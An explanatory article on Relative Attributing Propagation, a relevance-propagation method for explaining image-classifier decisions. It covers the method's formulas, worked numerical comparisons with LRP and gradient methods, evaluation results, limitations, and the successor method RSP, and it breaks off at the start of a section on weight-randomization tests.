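# Relative Attributing Propagation and Jaesik Choi's work on attribution for deep networks

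## What attribution is, and the cancellation problem in relevance propagation

Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP) is a method for explaining the decisions of image classifiers. Given a trained neural network and a picture that the network has labelled "dog", RAP assigns each pixel a number, which is high if the pixel mattered a great deal to the label and negative if it hardly mattered. Nam, Gur and colleagues (2020) presented RAP at AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. They revised layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods dating from 2015, to fix one particular fault they saw in it.

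The paper's five authors are, in order, Woo-Jeoung Nam of Korea University, Shir Gur of Tel Aviv University, Jaesik Choi of KAIST (a South Korean research university), Lior Wolf of Facebook AI Research and Seong-Whan Lee of Korea University. Choi's *Curriculum Vitae* lists Lee as the corresponding author and Nam's adviser, and does not include RAP among the ten representative papers at the top. RAP therefore appears to be a paper from Lee's laboratory to which Choi contributed, though it is unknown which ideas were his.

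The funding ties Choi to the paper a little more closely. Nam and colleagues acknowledge a Korean government grant, No. 2017-0-01779. In the notes to its *Tutorials*, OpenXAIProject lists that number for an explainable AI project under the science ministry and XAIC, the Explainable Artificial Intelligence Center, with Korea University among the participants. Choi has directed the centre since July 2017, at first from UNIST, a university in Ulsan. Choi's laboratory, SAIL@UNIST, thanked the state agency behind the grant when it announced the centre, and *An Efficient Explorative Sampling Considering the Generative Boundaries* (2019), from Choi's own group, acknowledges the same number with the label "XAI". So the grant paid for the centre's programme. UNIST put the state's share at up to 15 billion won over four and a half years. R&D World's *UNIST Embarks on Developing Next-Generation Artificial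 Intelligence* (2017) gives the same sum over up to five years, while UNIST's *The Signboard Hanging Ceremony of Explainable AI Research Center* (2017) gives 1.5 billion, which looks like a slip. Lee attended the opening. This evidence places RAP inside a consortium that Choi led, but it does not show that Choi led the work on RAP.

The paper's claim also changed while it was in preprint. The first version, of 1 April 2019, had three authors and claimed to separate positive from negative attributions "precisely". By 15 September, the abstract of *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) described separating "relevant (positive) and irrelevant (negative)" attributions according to relative influence between layers. In most methods a negative score marks evidence against the label, but in the later RAP it marks a lack of importance, so anyone who assumes the older meaning will misread a RAP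 picture.

### Attribution and the gradient methods

An image classifier is a function $F$ that takes pixel values $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and returns a score for each class. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, one per input feature, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the score. The numbers form a heatmap when laid out in the shape of the image and coloured by size and sign. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they define "contribution", which this definition leaves open.

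The simplest candidate is the gradient, $\partial F / \partial x_i$, which measures how fast the score would change if pixel $i$ became slightly brighter. It is easy to compute because the software that trains networks already calculates such derivatives. But it measures sensitivity at a single point, and a score can be insensitive to the very feature that produced it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU, the standard nonlinearity in these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, and it is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit even though it is the only variable.

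Input times gradient, $x_i \cdot \partial F/\partial x_i$, extends an idea from linear models. If a score is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, then feature $i$ contributes exactly $w_i x_i$, and in a deep network the gradient can serve as the coefficient $w_i$. The lecture slides *Explainable AI* (2019) cover the case of a piecewise linear function with $f(tx) = t f(x)$ for every $t \geq 0$, for which the products add up to exactly $f(x)$. ReLU networks have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added inside the neurons). With biases, the sum can differ from the score, as in the example above, where the product is $2 \times 0 = 0$ and the score is 1. A pixel with value zero also gets zero attribution, however much the network depended on its being dark.

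Integrated Gradients (IG), the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with the flat-region problem by collecting gradients along the way instead of only at the end. It needs a baseline $x'$, a neutral input such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

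In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is $2 \times ½ = 1$, the whole change in the score. The attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a sum over about 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. Paths other than a straight line are possible, and Choi's group later worked on them.

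### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP produces a similar accounting without a path. It distributes the output score backward through the network, one layer at a time, to the pixels. The amount each neuron receives is its relevance. In the output layer, the neuron for the class being explained has a relevance equal to the full score, and the other neurons have zero relevance.

The sharing depends on what each neuron put into the forward calculation. A neuron $j$ receives activations $a_i$ from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, and adds up the results before applying its ReLU. The contribution of $i$ to $j$ is therefore

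$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$$

and it is positive if $i$ pushed $j$ up and negative if $i$ held it down. The basic rule divides $j$'s relevance $R_j$ in proportion:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

The fractions for each $j$ sum to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer: $\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = F(x)$. This is the conservation rule. If there is a bias term, it must either take a share of the relevance or be ignored. Conservation is a sensible but weak check, because a rule that gave the entire score to the top-left pixel would also satisfy it.

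In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule reduces to input times gradient. Suppose each upper neuron's relevance equals its activation times the gradient of the score with respect to it, $R_j = a_j g_j$. For an active neuron, $a_j$ equals $\sum_k z_{kj}$, so it cancels the denominator, and neuron $i$ receives $a_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j$, summed over the active neurons. By the chain rule, this is $a_i$ times its own gradient. The same step applies at every layer down to the pixels.

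What drives people to other rules is mostly the denominator. If a neuron receives contributions of +100 and −99, they sum to 1, and the basic rule hands out 100 times the neuron's relevance to one side and −99 times to the other. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, with the denominator's own sign, which damps such explosions and swallows a little relevance in the process. LRP-αβ goes further and treats the positive and negative contributions as two separate pools:

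$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

$z^+$ keeps only the positive contributions and $z^-$ the negative ones. Neuron $j$ distributes $\alpha R_j$ among the inputs that contributed positively and $-\beta R_j$ among those that contributed negatively. The condition $\alpha - \beta = 1$ preserves the total relevance, as long as $j$ has contributions of both kinds.

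Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions, and that LRP can violate this because its backward steps do not obey the chain rule. This objection is separate from the cancellation problem. For example, suppose a neuron with relevance 3 receives +2, +2 and −1 from three features. Under LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1, the features get 3, 3 and −3. If the first feature's neuron is replaced with two identical copies that contribute +4 and −2, the function is unchanged, but the features get 2, 2 and −1. Such redundancy could easily arise in training, so the objection matters in practice. RAP also works neuron by neuron and does not address it.

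### How relevance cancels

Nam and colleagues found a different problem. When LRP assigns both positive and negative relevance, the same pixels on an object receive large amounts of each. These cancel when the method adds them, so a part of the image that the network used heavily can end up with a score near zero, or with scattered positive and negative scores that are hard to interpret.

The arithmetic of LRP-αβ makes this hard to avoid. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with relevance $R$ passes down $2R$ and $-R$. The net amount is still $R$, but the gross amount, ignoring signs, is $3R$. If every neuron has contributions of both signs, the gross amount triples at each layer. After ten layers it is about 59,000 times the output score, while the net sum stays the same, so almost all of it has to cancel. Since neighbouring pixels feed many of the same neurons, much of the cancelling happens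 within the object.

An example shows how this affects a ranking. Two upper neurons, P and Q, each have a relevance of 5. Three lower neurons, A, B and C, contribute to them as follows.

| Lower neuron | Contribution to P | Contribution to Q | Total influence, ignoring sign | Relevance, α = 2, β = 1 | Relevance, α = 1, β = 0 | Relevance, basic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | −3.33 |
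| B | −1 | +1 | 2 | −3.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| C | 0 | +5 | 5 | 8.33 | 4.17 | 12.5 |

With α = 2 and β = 1, P gives 10 to A, its only positive contributor, and −5 to B. Q gives −5 to A and splits 10 between B and C in the ratio 1 to 5, so B gets 1.67 and C gets 8.33. The totals are 5 for A, −3.33 for B and 8.33 for C, which sum to 10 as they should. But A ranks below C even though it has the largest influence of the three. Under the basic rule (and LRP-ε with a tiny ε), A's total is even negative.

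A defender of LRP could reply that subtracting is correct if the question is A's net effect on the output, since A raised P and lowered Q. The simplest way of completing the example supports this. In it, P and Q are ReLU neurons without biases that feed the output directly. Their activations are 3 and 2, so for each to hold relevance 5 under the basic rule, their output weights must be 5/3 and 5/2, which gives a score of 10. If A is switched off, P falls to zero, Q rises from 2 to 6, and the score rises to 15. A was therefore holding the output down, so the minus sign in the last column is right, and a method that showed A as the strongest support for the label would have the direction wrong.

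The same check also partly supports Nam and colleagues. Switching off C lowers the score by 5, and switching off B lowers it by less than 1. A and C therefore matter equally in size, and B barely matters. This is much closer to the ranking by total influence than to the basic rule's values of −3.33, 0.83 and 12.5. It is reasonable to ask both how much the network used a neuron and whether the neuron raised or lowered the score, but a single signed number in which positive and negative contributions cancel can be a poor measure of the first.

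A simple way to avoid cancellation within LRP is to set α = 1 and β = 0. This removes the negative pool, so A ranks first, followed by C and then B. But if the output score is positive, every score is then zero or positive, so the heatmap can only distinguish the background by making it faint. RAP ranks neurons by the absolute size of their influence and gives negative scores only to the weakest.

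## How RAP scores neurons by the size of their influence

Like LRP, RAP starts from the score of the predicted class and passes it backward one layer at a time. It drops the signs of the contributions in the first step. In the layers below, it gives neurons relevance for negative contributions as well as positive ones. This makes the total relevance too large, so RAP subtracts the excess in equal amounts from every active neuron. This subtraction produces the negative scores in a RAP heatmap.

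### From the score to the last hidden layer

The score $f$ of the predicted class is the sum of the contributions $z_i = a_i w_i$ from the last hidden layer, plus a bias $b$. The bias belongs to no neuron in particular, so *Relative Attributing Propagation* spreads it by scaling every contribution by the same factor:

$$R_i = z_i \cdot \frac{f + b}{f}$$

The printed equation sums the contributions over all neurons, which would give every neuron the same relevance, but the surrounding text shows that each neuron gets its own. The bias factor also doesn't quite bring the total up to the score. If the score is 10 and the bias 0.5, the contributions sum to 9.5, and the scaling brings them to 9.975. The exact factor would be $f/(f-b)$. The gap hardly matters when the bias is small, and *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks in Medical Diagnosis* (Nam and Lee, 2021) omits the factor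 when restating the method.

RAP then replaces these values with their absolute values, rescaled to keep the same total:

$$R'_i = |R_i| \cdot \frac{\sum_k R_k}{\sum_k |R_k|}$$

Two neurons with relevance 6 and −2 have a total of 4 and an absolute total of 8, so RAP halves the absolute values and gets 3 and 1. This also limits the scores when contributions nearly cancel. The contributions of +100 and −99, which produce very large scores under the basic LRP rule, become about 0.503 and 0.497 under RAP.

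RAP takes absolute values only in this step, but no later step recovers the signs. After the rescaling, the neuron with −2, which lowered the score, is indistinguishable from one that raised it by 2.

Nam and Lee (2022), in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, use a picture of a dog and a cat to explain the reasoning for scoring neurons by the size of their influence. They sent relevance backward through the positive weights alone, then through the negative weights alone, and the two maps hardly differed. A strongly active neuron makes large contributions of both signs, so it receives most of the relevance either way. They conclude that such a neuron should get a large share whatever the sign. They also note a drawback: strongly active neurons also occur at edges and watermarks that have nothing to do with the decision.

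### Sharing out too much and subtracting the excess

From the last hidden layer down to the first, RAP repeats one procedure. Take a neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$. Let $P_j$ be the sum of the positive contributions it received and $N_j$ the sum of the negative ones, ignoring their sign. The positive contributors share the whole of $R_j$. The negative contributors share a further amount $\nu_j$, which depends on their part in the total:

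$$\nu_j = R_j \cdot \frac{N_j}{P_j + N_j}, \qquad \bar R_i = \sum_j \left( \frac{z_{ij}^+}{P_j}\, R_j + \frac{|z_{ij}^-|}{N_j}\, \nu_j \right)$$

Suppose $j$ has relevance 10 and received +9, +1 and −6 from three active neurons. The two neurons with positive contributions get 9 and 1. The third accounts for 6 of the 16 units of absolute contribution, so it gets $10 \times 6/16 = 3.75$. The denominator has to be the absolute total because the signed total, $9 + 1 - 6 = 4$, would give the third neuron 15, which is more than $j$'s relevance of 10. Nam, Gur and colleagues chose absolute values to avoid such inflated amounts.

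The three neurons now hold 13.75, which breaks conservation. RAP restores it by adding up the excess over the whole layer and subtracting an equal part from each active neuron:

$$R_i = \bar R_i - \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_j \nu_j$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the number of active neurons in the lower layer, and inactive neurons stay at zero. In the example, the excess of 3.75 comes to 1.25 per neuron. The strong supporter ends with 7.75, the weak supporter with −0.25 and the opponent with 2.5, which again sum to 10.

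In the cancellation example from the previous section, the same steps give A a score of 6, C 3.17 and B 0.83. The scores now follow the order of total influence, though B's stays positive even though B is by far the weakest of the three.

Nam, Choi and Lee (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation by Analyzing Comparative Gradients*, describe RAP as ordering neurons by absolute value and not by sign. RAP's formulas do this only approximately, because they give negative contributions less weight. Each unit of positive contribution receives $R_j/P_j$, while each unit of negative contribution receives $R_j/(P_j+N_j)$. If the contributions were +6, +4 and −6 and $R_j$ were 10, the neurons would get 6, 4 and 3.75 before the subtraction, so the −6 neuron would rank below the +4 neuron. The 2022 method of Nam and Lee removes this difference in weighting by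 using the absolute values of the weights directly.

One layer further down, some of the incoming relevance is already negative. Suppose the weak supporter, with its −0.25, had received contributions of +3 and −1 from two neurons. The first gets −0.25 and the second −0.0625, before the next subtraction. Both lose relevance because they fed an unimportant neuron, and the one that contributed more loses more. A neuron that feeds both important and unimportant neurons receives positive relevance from some and negative relevance from others, and these can cancel. Cancellation is therefore still possible in RAP, but it no longer comes from a neuron supporting one unit and opposing another.

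### The last step, to the pixels

Between the first hidden layer and the image, RAP switches to the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule, which it credits to Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the paper that introduced LRP. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) derives it for inputs that lie between a lowest value $l$ and a highest value $h$, as pixels do:

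$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l\, w_{ij}^+ - h\, w_{ij}^-}{\sum_k \left( x_k w_{kj} - l\, w_{kj}^+ - h\, w_{kj}^- \right)}\, R_j$$

The numerator equals $(x_i - l)\,w_{ij}$ when the weight is positive and $(x_i - h)\,w_{ij}$ when it is negative, so it never falls below zero. It measures how much more the pixel contributes to neuron $j$ than the smallest contribution any allowed pixel value could make. In an image with values from 0 to 1, a black pixel with value 0 and a weight of −2 gets a numerator of 2, while input times gradient would give it a score of 0.

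Since every share is zero or positive, the rule creates no new negative scores. A pixel is blue in a RAP picture only because it feeds first-hidden-layer neurons whose relevance is already negative.

### What a negative score means

The example of +9, +1 and −6 shows how differently the methods treat the same neuron. Suppose that $j$ has no bias and is the only neuron feeding the score, with a weight of 2.5. Its activation is 4, so the score is 10. For comparison, the last row of the table shows how switching off each of the three lower neurons on its own changes the score.

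| | Strong supporter (+9) | Weak supporter (+1) | Opponent (−6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε, tiny ε | 22.5 | 2.5 | −15 |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 18 | 2 | −10 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| RAP before the subtraction | 9 | 1 | 3.75 |
| RAP | 7.75 | −0.25 | 2.5 |
| Change in score when switched off | −10 | −2.5 | +15 |

The LRP rules that allow negative relevance give the right direction for all three neurons. LRP-ε also gets the exact amounts for the weak supporter and the opponent, but it overestimates the strong supporter's effect because the ReLU stops the activation from falling below zero. RAP gets two of the three directions wrong if its signs are read the same way as LRP's. It gives the weak supporter a negative value, although removing that neuron would lower the score by a quarter, and it gives the opponent a positive value, although removing that one would raise the score to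 25.

That is the usual reading in applied work. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to microscope images of tissue, explains that red pixels favour the class and blue ones contradict it. In *What is relevant in a text document?*, an LRP score can also show that an input is not involved in the decision, in which case the score is close to zero.

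In RAP, an input of little importance has a negative score, and a score near zero means intermediate importance. *Relative Attributing Propagation* describes this scale in several ways. The abstract describes it as running "from highly relevant to highly irrelevant", while the explanation of the formulas says that negative relevance indicates a relatively lower priority for the prediction. The second description is much closer to the arithmetic, because a neuron that supplies a quarter of an activation is not irrelevant to it and only looks unimportant beside contributions of 9 and 6. The word "relevant" is more accurate than "irrelevant", as long as it is understood to include relevance against the label. Nam and Lee's 2021 paper labels red and blue as high and low relevance, which is probably the safest wording.

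The term "highly irrelevant" is also odd because no neuron can have less influence than none. A neuron gets a strongly negative score by contributing a lot to neurons that themselves ranked low, as the neuron with +3 did above. Inactive neurons contribute nothing, but they keep a score of zero and so rank above the weak supporter. Nam and Lee noticed this too, and in 2022 they changed the rules so that inactive neurons, which they called the most irrelevant to the output, receive negative relevance.

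Someone who wants to know what in a tissue sample counted against a diagnosis of cancer needs a signed map like that of LRP-ε, because a RAP map could show the strongest counter-evidence in red. But RAP gives a more direct answer to someone who wants to know which parts of the picture the network relied on most, in either direction. They don't have to work out whether a pale region was unimportant or contained strong evidence for and against that cancelled out. RAP's scores in the example also have far less to cancel, since their absolute values add up to 10.5, compared with 40 for LRP-ε and 30 for LRP with α = 2 and β = 1.

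Neither map does much to explain why the network classified an image as a dog rather than a cat. Gu, Yang and Tresp found in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) that LRP's explanations do not discriminate between classes, and Nam, Choi and Lee concede the same about RAP.

The way software draws a RAP map can make it easier to misread. The code on OpenXAI's documentation page *RAP* divides the positive scores by the largest positive score and the negative scores by the magnitude of the most negative one before drawing them. Pixels with scores of 7.75, −0.25 and 2.5 would be drawn as 1, −1 and 0.32. The weakly supporting pixel (−0.25) would get the deepest blue, although its score is 31 times smaller in magnitude than that of the strongest red pixel.

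### Where zero falls

The equal subtraction determines which neurons end up red and which blue, but conservation does not justify it. RAP could have conserved the relevance of 10 by splitting it in proportion to absolute contributions from the start. The three neurons would then receive 5.625, 0.625 and 3.75, all positive, with no excess to subtract. The excess arises only because RAP assigns the full 10 to the supporters and then assigns additional relevance to the opponent.

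Nam, Gur and colleagues use the excess to push the scores of the least important neurons below zero. They spread it evenly because of how feature maps behave. Each feature map is a grid of neurons in a convolutional layer that detects one pattern across the image. Different maps are active in different places, and subtracting the same value from every active neuron is supposed to avoid losing the important parts of any one map. This is a fair argument for equal amounts, since they preserve the order of the active neurons' scores and the gaps between them. But it doesn't settle how large the amounts should be, which determines which neurons score below zero.

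In RAP, the amount subtracted from each neuron depends on things that have little to do with that neuron's importance. Suppose the layer contains seven more active neurons that contribute nothing to $j$. The excess of 3.75 is then spread over ten neurons instead of three, so each loses 0.375. The weak supporter moves from −0.25 to 0.625 and changes from blue to red, although its contribution and its relation to $j$ are unchanged. If the opponent's −6 had instead been +6, there would be no negative contributions and therefore no excess, and the weak supporter would again end at 0.625. It is hard to see why a method based on size and not sign should score the same small contribution as irrelevant in one case and relevant in the other.

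The later papers set the zero point differently. In the example, RAP turns a neuron negative if its score before the subtraction is less than about 27% of the layer's average. Relative Sectional Propagation (RSP), the successor to RAP that Nam and colleagues published with Choi, doubles every score and then subtracts the layer's average from each active neuron, so neurons below half the average turn negative. The 2022 method subtracts the same total in every layer, but skips the subtraction at 1×1 convolutions, which only mix feature maps at a single position, because it would distort the map there. Since the three papers use different cut-offs, it seems best to treat the border between red and blue as a convention and to trust the order of the scores more than their signs.

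The later papers defend the subtraction mainly by its result, the separation of foreground from background. In 2022, Nam and Lee ran their method with and without the subtraction and checked how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object. The subtraction raised the rate from 83.3% to 87.2% on a VGG network and from 86.4% to 88.5% on a ResNet, two standard image classifiers. On the difficult images, the gains were 3.7 and 3 percentage points. Subtracting one number from every active neuron cannot change which of them ranks highest in that layer, so the improvement must come from the effect of the negative scores as they pass through the layers below. The test supports the subtraction as a way of finding objects, but the network does not necessarily rely on a pixel just because it lies inside the object.

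## What the tests of RAP show about objects, classes and faithfulness

A heatmap has objectness if its high scores coincide with the object in the picture. It is class-discriminative if the map for "dog" differs from the map for "cat", and it is faithful if it reflects what the network used. A heatmap can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a hand-drawn outline of every dog would have perfect objectness but contain no information about the classifier. RAP does very well on objectness but badly at distinguishing classes, and its faithfulness is largely untested.

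### Finding the object

The experiments in *Relative Attributing Propagation* use VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both standard at the time, and photographs from the ImageNet and Pascal VOC collections. One measure, the outside-inside ratio, compares the scores outside a box around the object with those inside it:

$$\mu = \frac{\bar R^{+}_{\text{out}} + \bar R^{-}_{\text{in}}}{\bar R^{+}_{\text{in}} + \bar R^{-}_{\text{out}}}$$

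Here $\bar R^+$ is the average positive score per pixel in a region and $\bar R^-$ is the average size of the negative scores. A lower ratio is better. A second version of the ratio ignores the negative scores.

The other main measure, mIOU, turns each heatmap into a mask and compares it with a human-drawn outline of the object. It divides the area the two share by the area either covers, so a perfect mask scores 100. The test used 4,276 pictures from ImageNet and 1,449 from Pascal VOC. The results for VGG-16 were as follows.

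| Method | Ratio, all scores | Ratio, positive scores only | Overlap, ImageNet | Overlap, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 0.252 | 0.341 | 62.23 | 55.60 |
| Pattern Attribution | – | 0.415 | 58.05 | – |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | – | 0.474 | 55.78 | 49.82 |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.616 | 0.524 | 50.86 | 46.85 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.069 | 0.427 | 49.87 | 43.63 |
| Gradient | – | 0.619 | 49.30 | 46.07 |
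| Integrated Gradients | 1.230 | 0.827 | 45.90 | 34.39 |
| Input times gradient | 0.989 | 0.691 | 44.01 | 31.69 |

Pattern Attribution is a relevance method that first estimates which part of a neuron's input is signal and which is noise. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass. RAP ranks first in every column. Its score of 62.23 on ImageNet is a strong result for a method that was never trained to find objects. On the same pictures, four systems built specifically to find objects scored between 57.30 and 64.22, some with extra supervision such as bounding boxes.

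The first column makes RAP look better than it is, however, because the formula favors negative scores outside the box, which RAP produces by design. Suppose every pixel inside the box scores 4 and every pixel outside scores 1, which gives a ratio of 0.25. Subtracting 2 from every pixel's score leaves 2 inside and −1 outside, and the ratio drops to a perfect score of 0, although the order of the pixels hasn't changed. RAP subtracts in the hidden layers, but the effect is similar.

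The formula also penalises methods in which a negative score means evidence against the label, since such evidence can lie on the object. If a map's positive and negative scores balance within each region, the ratio is 1, even if nearly all the relevance is on the object. This seems to have happened to input times gradient, which scores 0.989 with the negative scores and 0.691 without them.

Ignoring the negative scores reduces RAP's lead over LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, but doesn't remove it. On ResNet-50, the ratio for positive scores alone is 0.166 for RAP and 0.299 for LRP. Even this comparison isn't quite neutral, because the subtraction also removes weak positive scores from the background. When Nam and Lee used the ratio again in 2022, they first rescaled all scores to lie between 0 and 1, which removes the reward for negative scores.

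The overlap results are harder to dismiss. The masks depend on where zero falls, because maps with negative scores were cut at zero and all-positive maps at their mean. But *Relative Attributing Propagation* reports stable results with other cut-offs, including percentiles, which depend only on how the pixels rank by score. A more serious gap is that the table has no row for a map made without the network, such as a fixed blob in the middle of the picture. Objects in photographs are often near the centre, so it is unclear how much of the 62.23 depends on information from the classifier.

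### Deleting the unimportant pixels

A third test in the paper comes closer to measuring faithfulness. It takes 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, sets the 100 lowest-scored pixels in each to zero, checks the network's accuracy, and repeats this until 4,000 pixels are zero, about 8% of a picture at the usual input size of 224 by 224. Accuracy hardly changed with RAP's scores but fell quickly with those of the other methods that assign negative relevance.

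This shows that the network could still classify the pictures without the pixels RAP ranked lowest. The test is less useful for comparing methods. LRP gives its lowest scores to the strongest evidence against the label, so deleting those pixels should raise the network's score for that label. The test can't detect this improvement, because every picture was correctly classified at the start and accuracy could not rise.

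The position of the deleted pixels also matters. In a photograph of a guenon, a kind of monkey, Nam and Lee deleted the 4,000 pixels that RAP scored highest, which were clustered in the middle of the face, and the prediction stayed the same, but deleting 4,000 random pixels changed it to "shower cap". They conclude that scattered damage disturbs a network more than damage in one place. RAP's lowest-scored pixels probably lie together in the background, whereas LRP's are scattered, so some of RAP's advantage may come from the shape of the deleted area. The example also raises some doubt about RAP's scores, since deleting the pixels it ranked highest did not change the label.

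Gur, Ali and Wolf (2020) got a similar result in a larger test, reported in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*. They masked a growing portion of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, starting with the lowest-scoring parts, and measured the area under the accuracy curve for VGG-19. RAP scored 38.7, just behind their new method at 38.9 and ahead of LRP at 26.8 and Integrated Gradients at 10.4. Gur and Wolf are also authors of RAP, so this isn't an independent test, although here RAP was competing with their new method.

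In the segmentation tests, RAP again came second on ImageNet, with 78.8% of pixels correct. On Pascal VOC its mean average precision was 39.6, below LRP (40.8) and Grad-CAM (41.7), a coarse class-specific method that works from a late convolutional layer. The ranking therefore depends on the data and the measure. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) also found that the rankings of eight attribution methods were inconsistent across combinations of network and dataset, even with a refined deletion test. RAP's lead on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 is weak evidence that it would lead on other networks.

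### A classifier that relies on a watermark

Objectness is evidence of faithfulness only if the network uses the object. Suppose a stock-photo agency stamps a watermark on all its horse pictures and a classifier learns to recognise the watermark. In a picture of 10,000 pixels, the box around the horse contains 2,500 and the watermark lies outside it. A map that puts 90% of its relevance on the watermark and 10% on the horse is roughly right, but its outside-inside ratio is 3, worse than any in the table above. A map with the percentages reversed is badly wrong but has an excellent ratio of 0.04.

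RAP produces the wrong map in the following hypothetical case. The horse score depends on a single neuron, with a weight of 2. That neuron receives +5 from a neuron that detects the watermark, and +30 and −30 from two neurons that respond to the horse. Its activation is 5, so the score is 10. Removing the watermark would reduce the score to 0, but removing the horse would leave it at 10.

| | Watermark | Horse, both neurons together |
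|---|---|---|
| Drop in score when removed | 10 | 0 |
| LRP, basic rule | 10 | 0 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 1.43 | 8.57 |
| RAP | −0.11 | 10.11 |

RAP assigns all the credit to the horse and marks the watermark as irrelevant. The basic rule gives the correct result because the horse neurons receive +60 and −60, which cancel, and the horse has no net effect. RAP was designed to prevent this cancellation. LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 errs in the same direction as RAP, but by less.

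The exact balance between the horse neurons is contrived. In a trained network, their contributions would cancel only partly, and the watermark might produce strong activations. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, note that methods with modified backpropagation rules have detected spurious correlations, so RAP would not necessarily miss a real watermark. But the example shows how RAP can clearly highlight an object that the network does not depend on.

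To find out how often this happens, researchers could train a classifier on watermarked images of horses, confirm that it relies on the watermark by removing it, and see which part of the image RAP colours red. The main experiments on RAP don't include such a test. Later work from the same group treats relevance on watermarks as a fault of earlier methods. That is reasonable if the network ignores the watermark, but finding out whether it does is one of the main reasons to use an attribution method.

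The problem also arises, in a milder form, when the network does use the object. Nam and Lee point out that the parts of an object are unlikely to all matter equally. A map scores best on the overlap measure when it fills the object's whole outline, so a map that correctly showed a network using only the face would score lower.

### Telling classes apart

RAP's failure to distinguish classes is much better established. Gur and colleagues took pictures with two clearly visible objects and explained each class separately, and RAP's maps for the two classes looked alike. When they switched from the predicted class to the true one in their deletion test, Grad-CAM's score rose from 37.8 to 39.4, while RAP's stayed at 38.7. Nam, Choi and Lee concede the problem and attribute it to a tendency they call "winner always wins", in which strongly active neurons receive most of the relevance, whichever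 class it starts from.

RSP, the successor to RAP, addresses this problem by including the competition between classes in the starting scores. For a picture in which the network recognises both a horse and a rider, RSP explains "horse" as follows.

1. RSP makes a map for each class at the last convolutional layer. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the average gradient of the class score over the neuron's feature map, sets negative values to zero and scales the largest to 1. It then subtracts the "person" map from the "horse" map. A neuron with 0.8 for horse and 0.3 for person gets 0.5.
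2. It removes conflicting units. If the neurons at one position have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, their sum is positive, so RSP sets the −0.2 to zero. Such leftovers would otherwise cancel against their neighbours further down. RSP then scales the positive scores so that their total is twice that of the negative ones.
3. It passes the positive and negative scores down one layer separately, with larger shares for neurons with more influence, as in RAP.
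4. It shifts the scores so that weak neurons become negative.

RSP repeats the last three steps down to the first layer. If there is more than one competing class, it multiplies the target's map by the number of competing classes, then subtracts their maps. A variant called c\*RSP treats every class other than the target as a competitor.

Negative scores have yet another meaning in RSP. In the horse map, the rider is negative (blue) because it belongs to a competing class, and the background is blue because of the shift. Neither implies that the blue region lowered the horse score. Nam, Choi and Lee observe that most networks learn the objects in a picture alongside each other rather than in competition, so the competition in an RSP map comes partly from the method.

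RSP roughly matches Grad-CAM at locating the right object and gives much finer detail. In the pointing game, which checks where the highest-scored pixel falls, RSP hit the right object 94.6% of the time for the classes that VGG-16 predicted on Pascal VOC 2007, compared with 94.5% for Grad-CAM and 88.0% for Guided Backprop. On the difficult pictures, RSP scored 90.3%, Grad-CAM 92.4% and Guided Backprop 78.4%. With ResNet-50 on the full set, RSP scored 90.9%, c\*RSP 94.9% and Grad-CAM 95.3%. The comparison doesn't include RAP, and Nam and Lee later left it out of theirs because it doesn't separate classes, so these tests don't measure the improvement over RAP.

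On ImageNet segmentation, RSP scored 60.81 and RAP 59.46, both in PyTorch, but RAP's original score, in Keras, was 62.23. RAP's two scores differ by 2.77 points, about twice the gap between the methods, so the comparison doesn't show that RSP is better at finding objects, although it is better at separating them.

### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

A weight-randomization test checks whether a heatmap depends on the network's trained weights, a basic requirement for faithfulness. It replaces those weights with random ones, usually starting from the last layer, and redraws the heatmap. This ruins the network's decisions, so a heatmap that explained the original decisions should change. If it stays the same, it can't have depended on the weights that were replaced.

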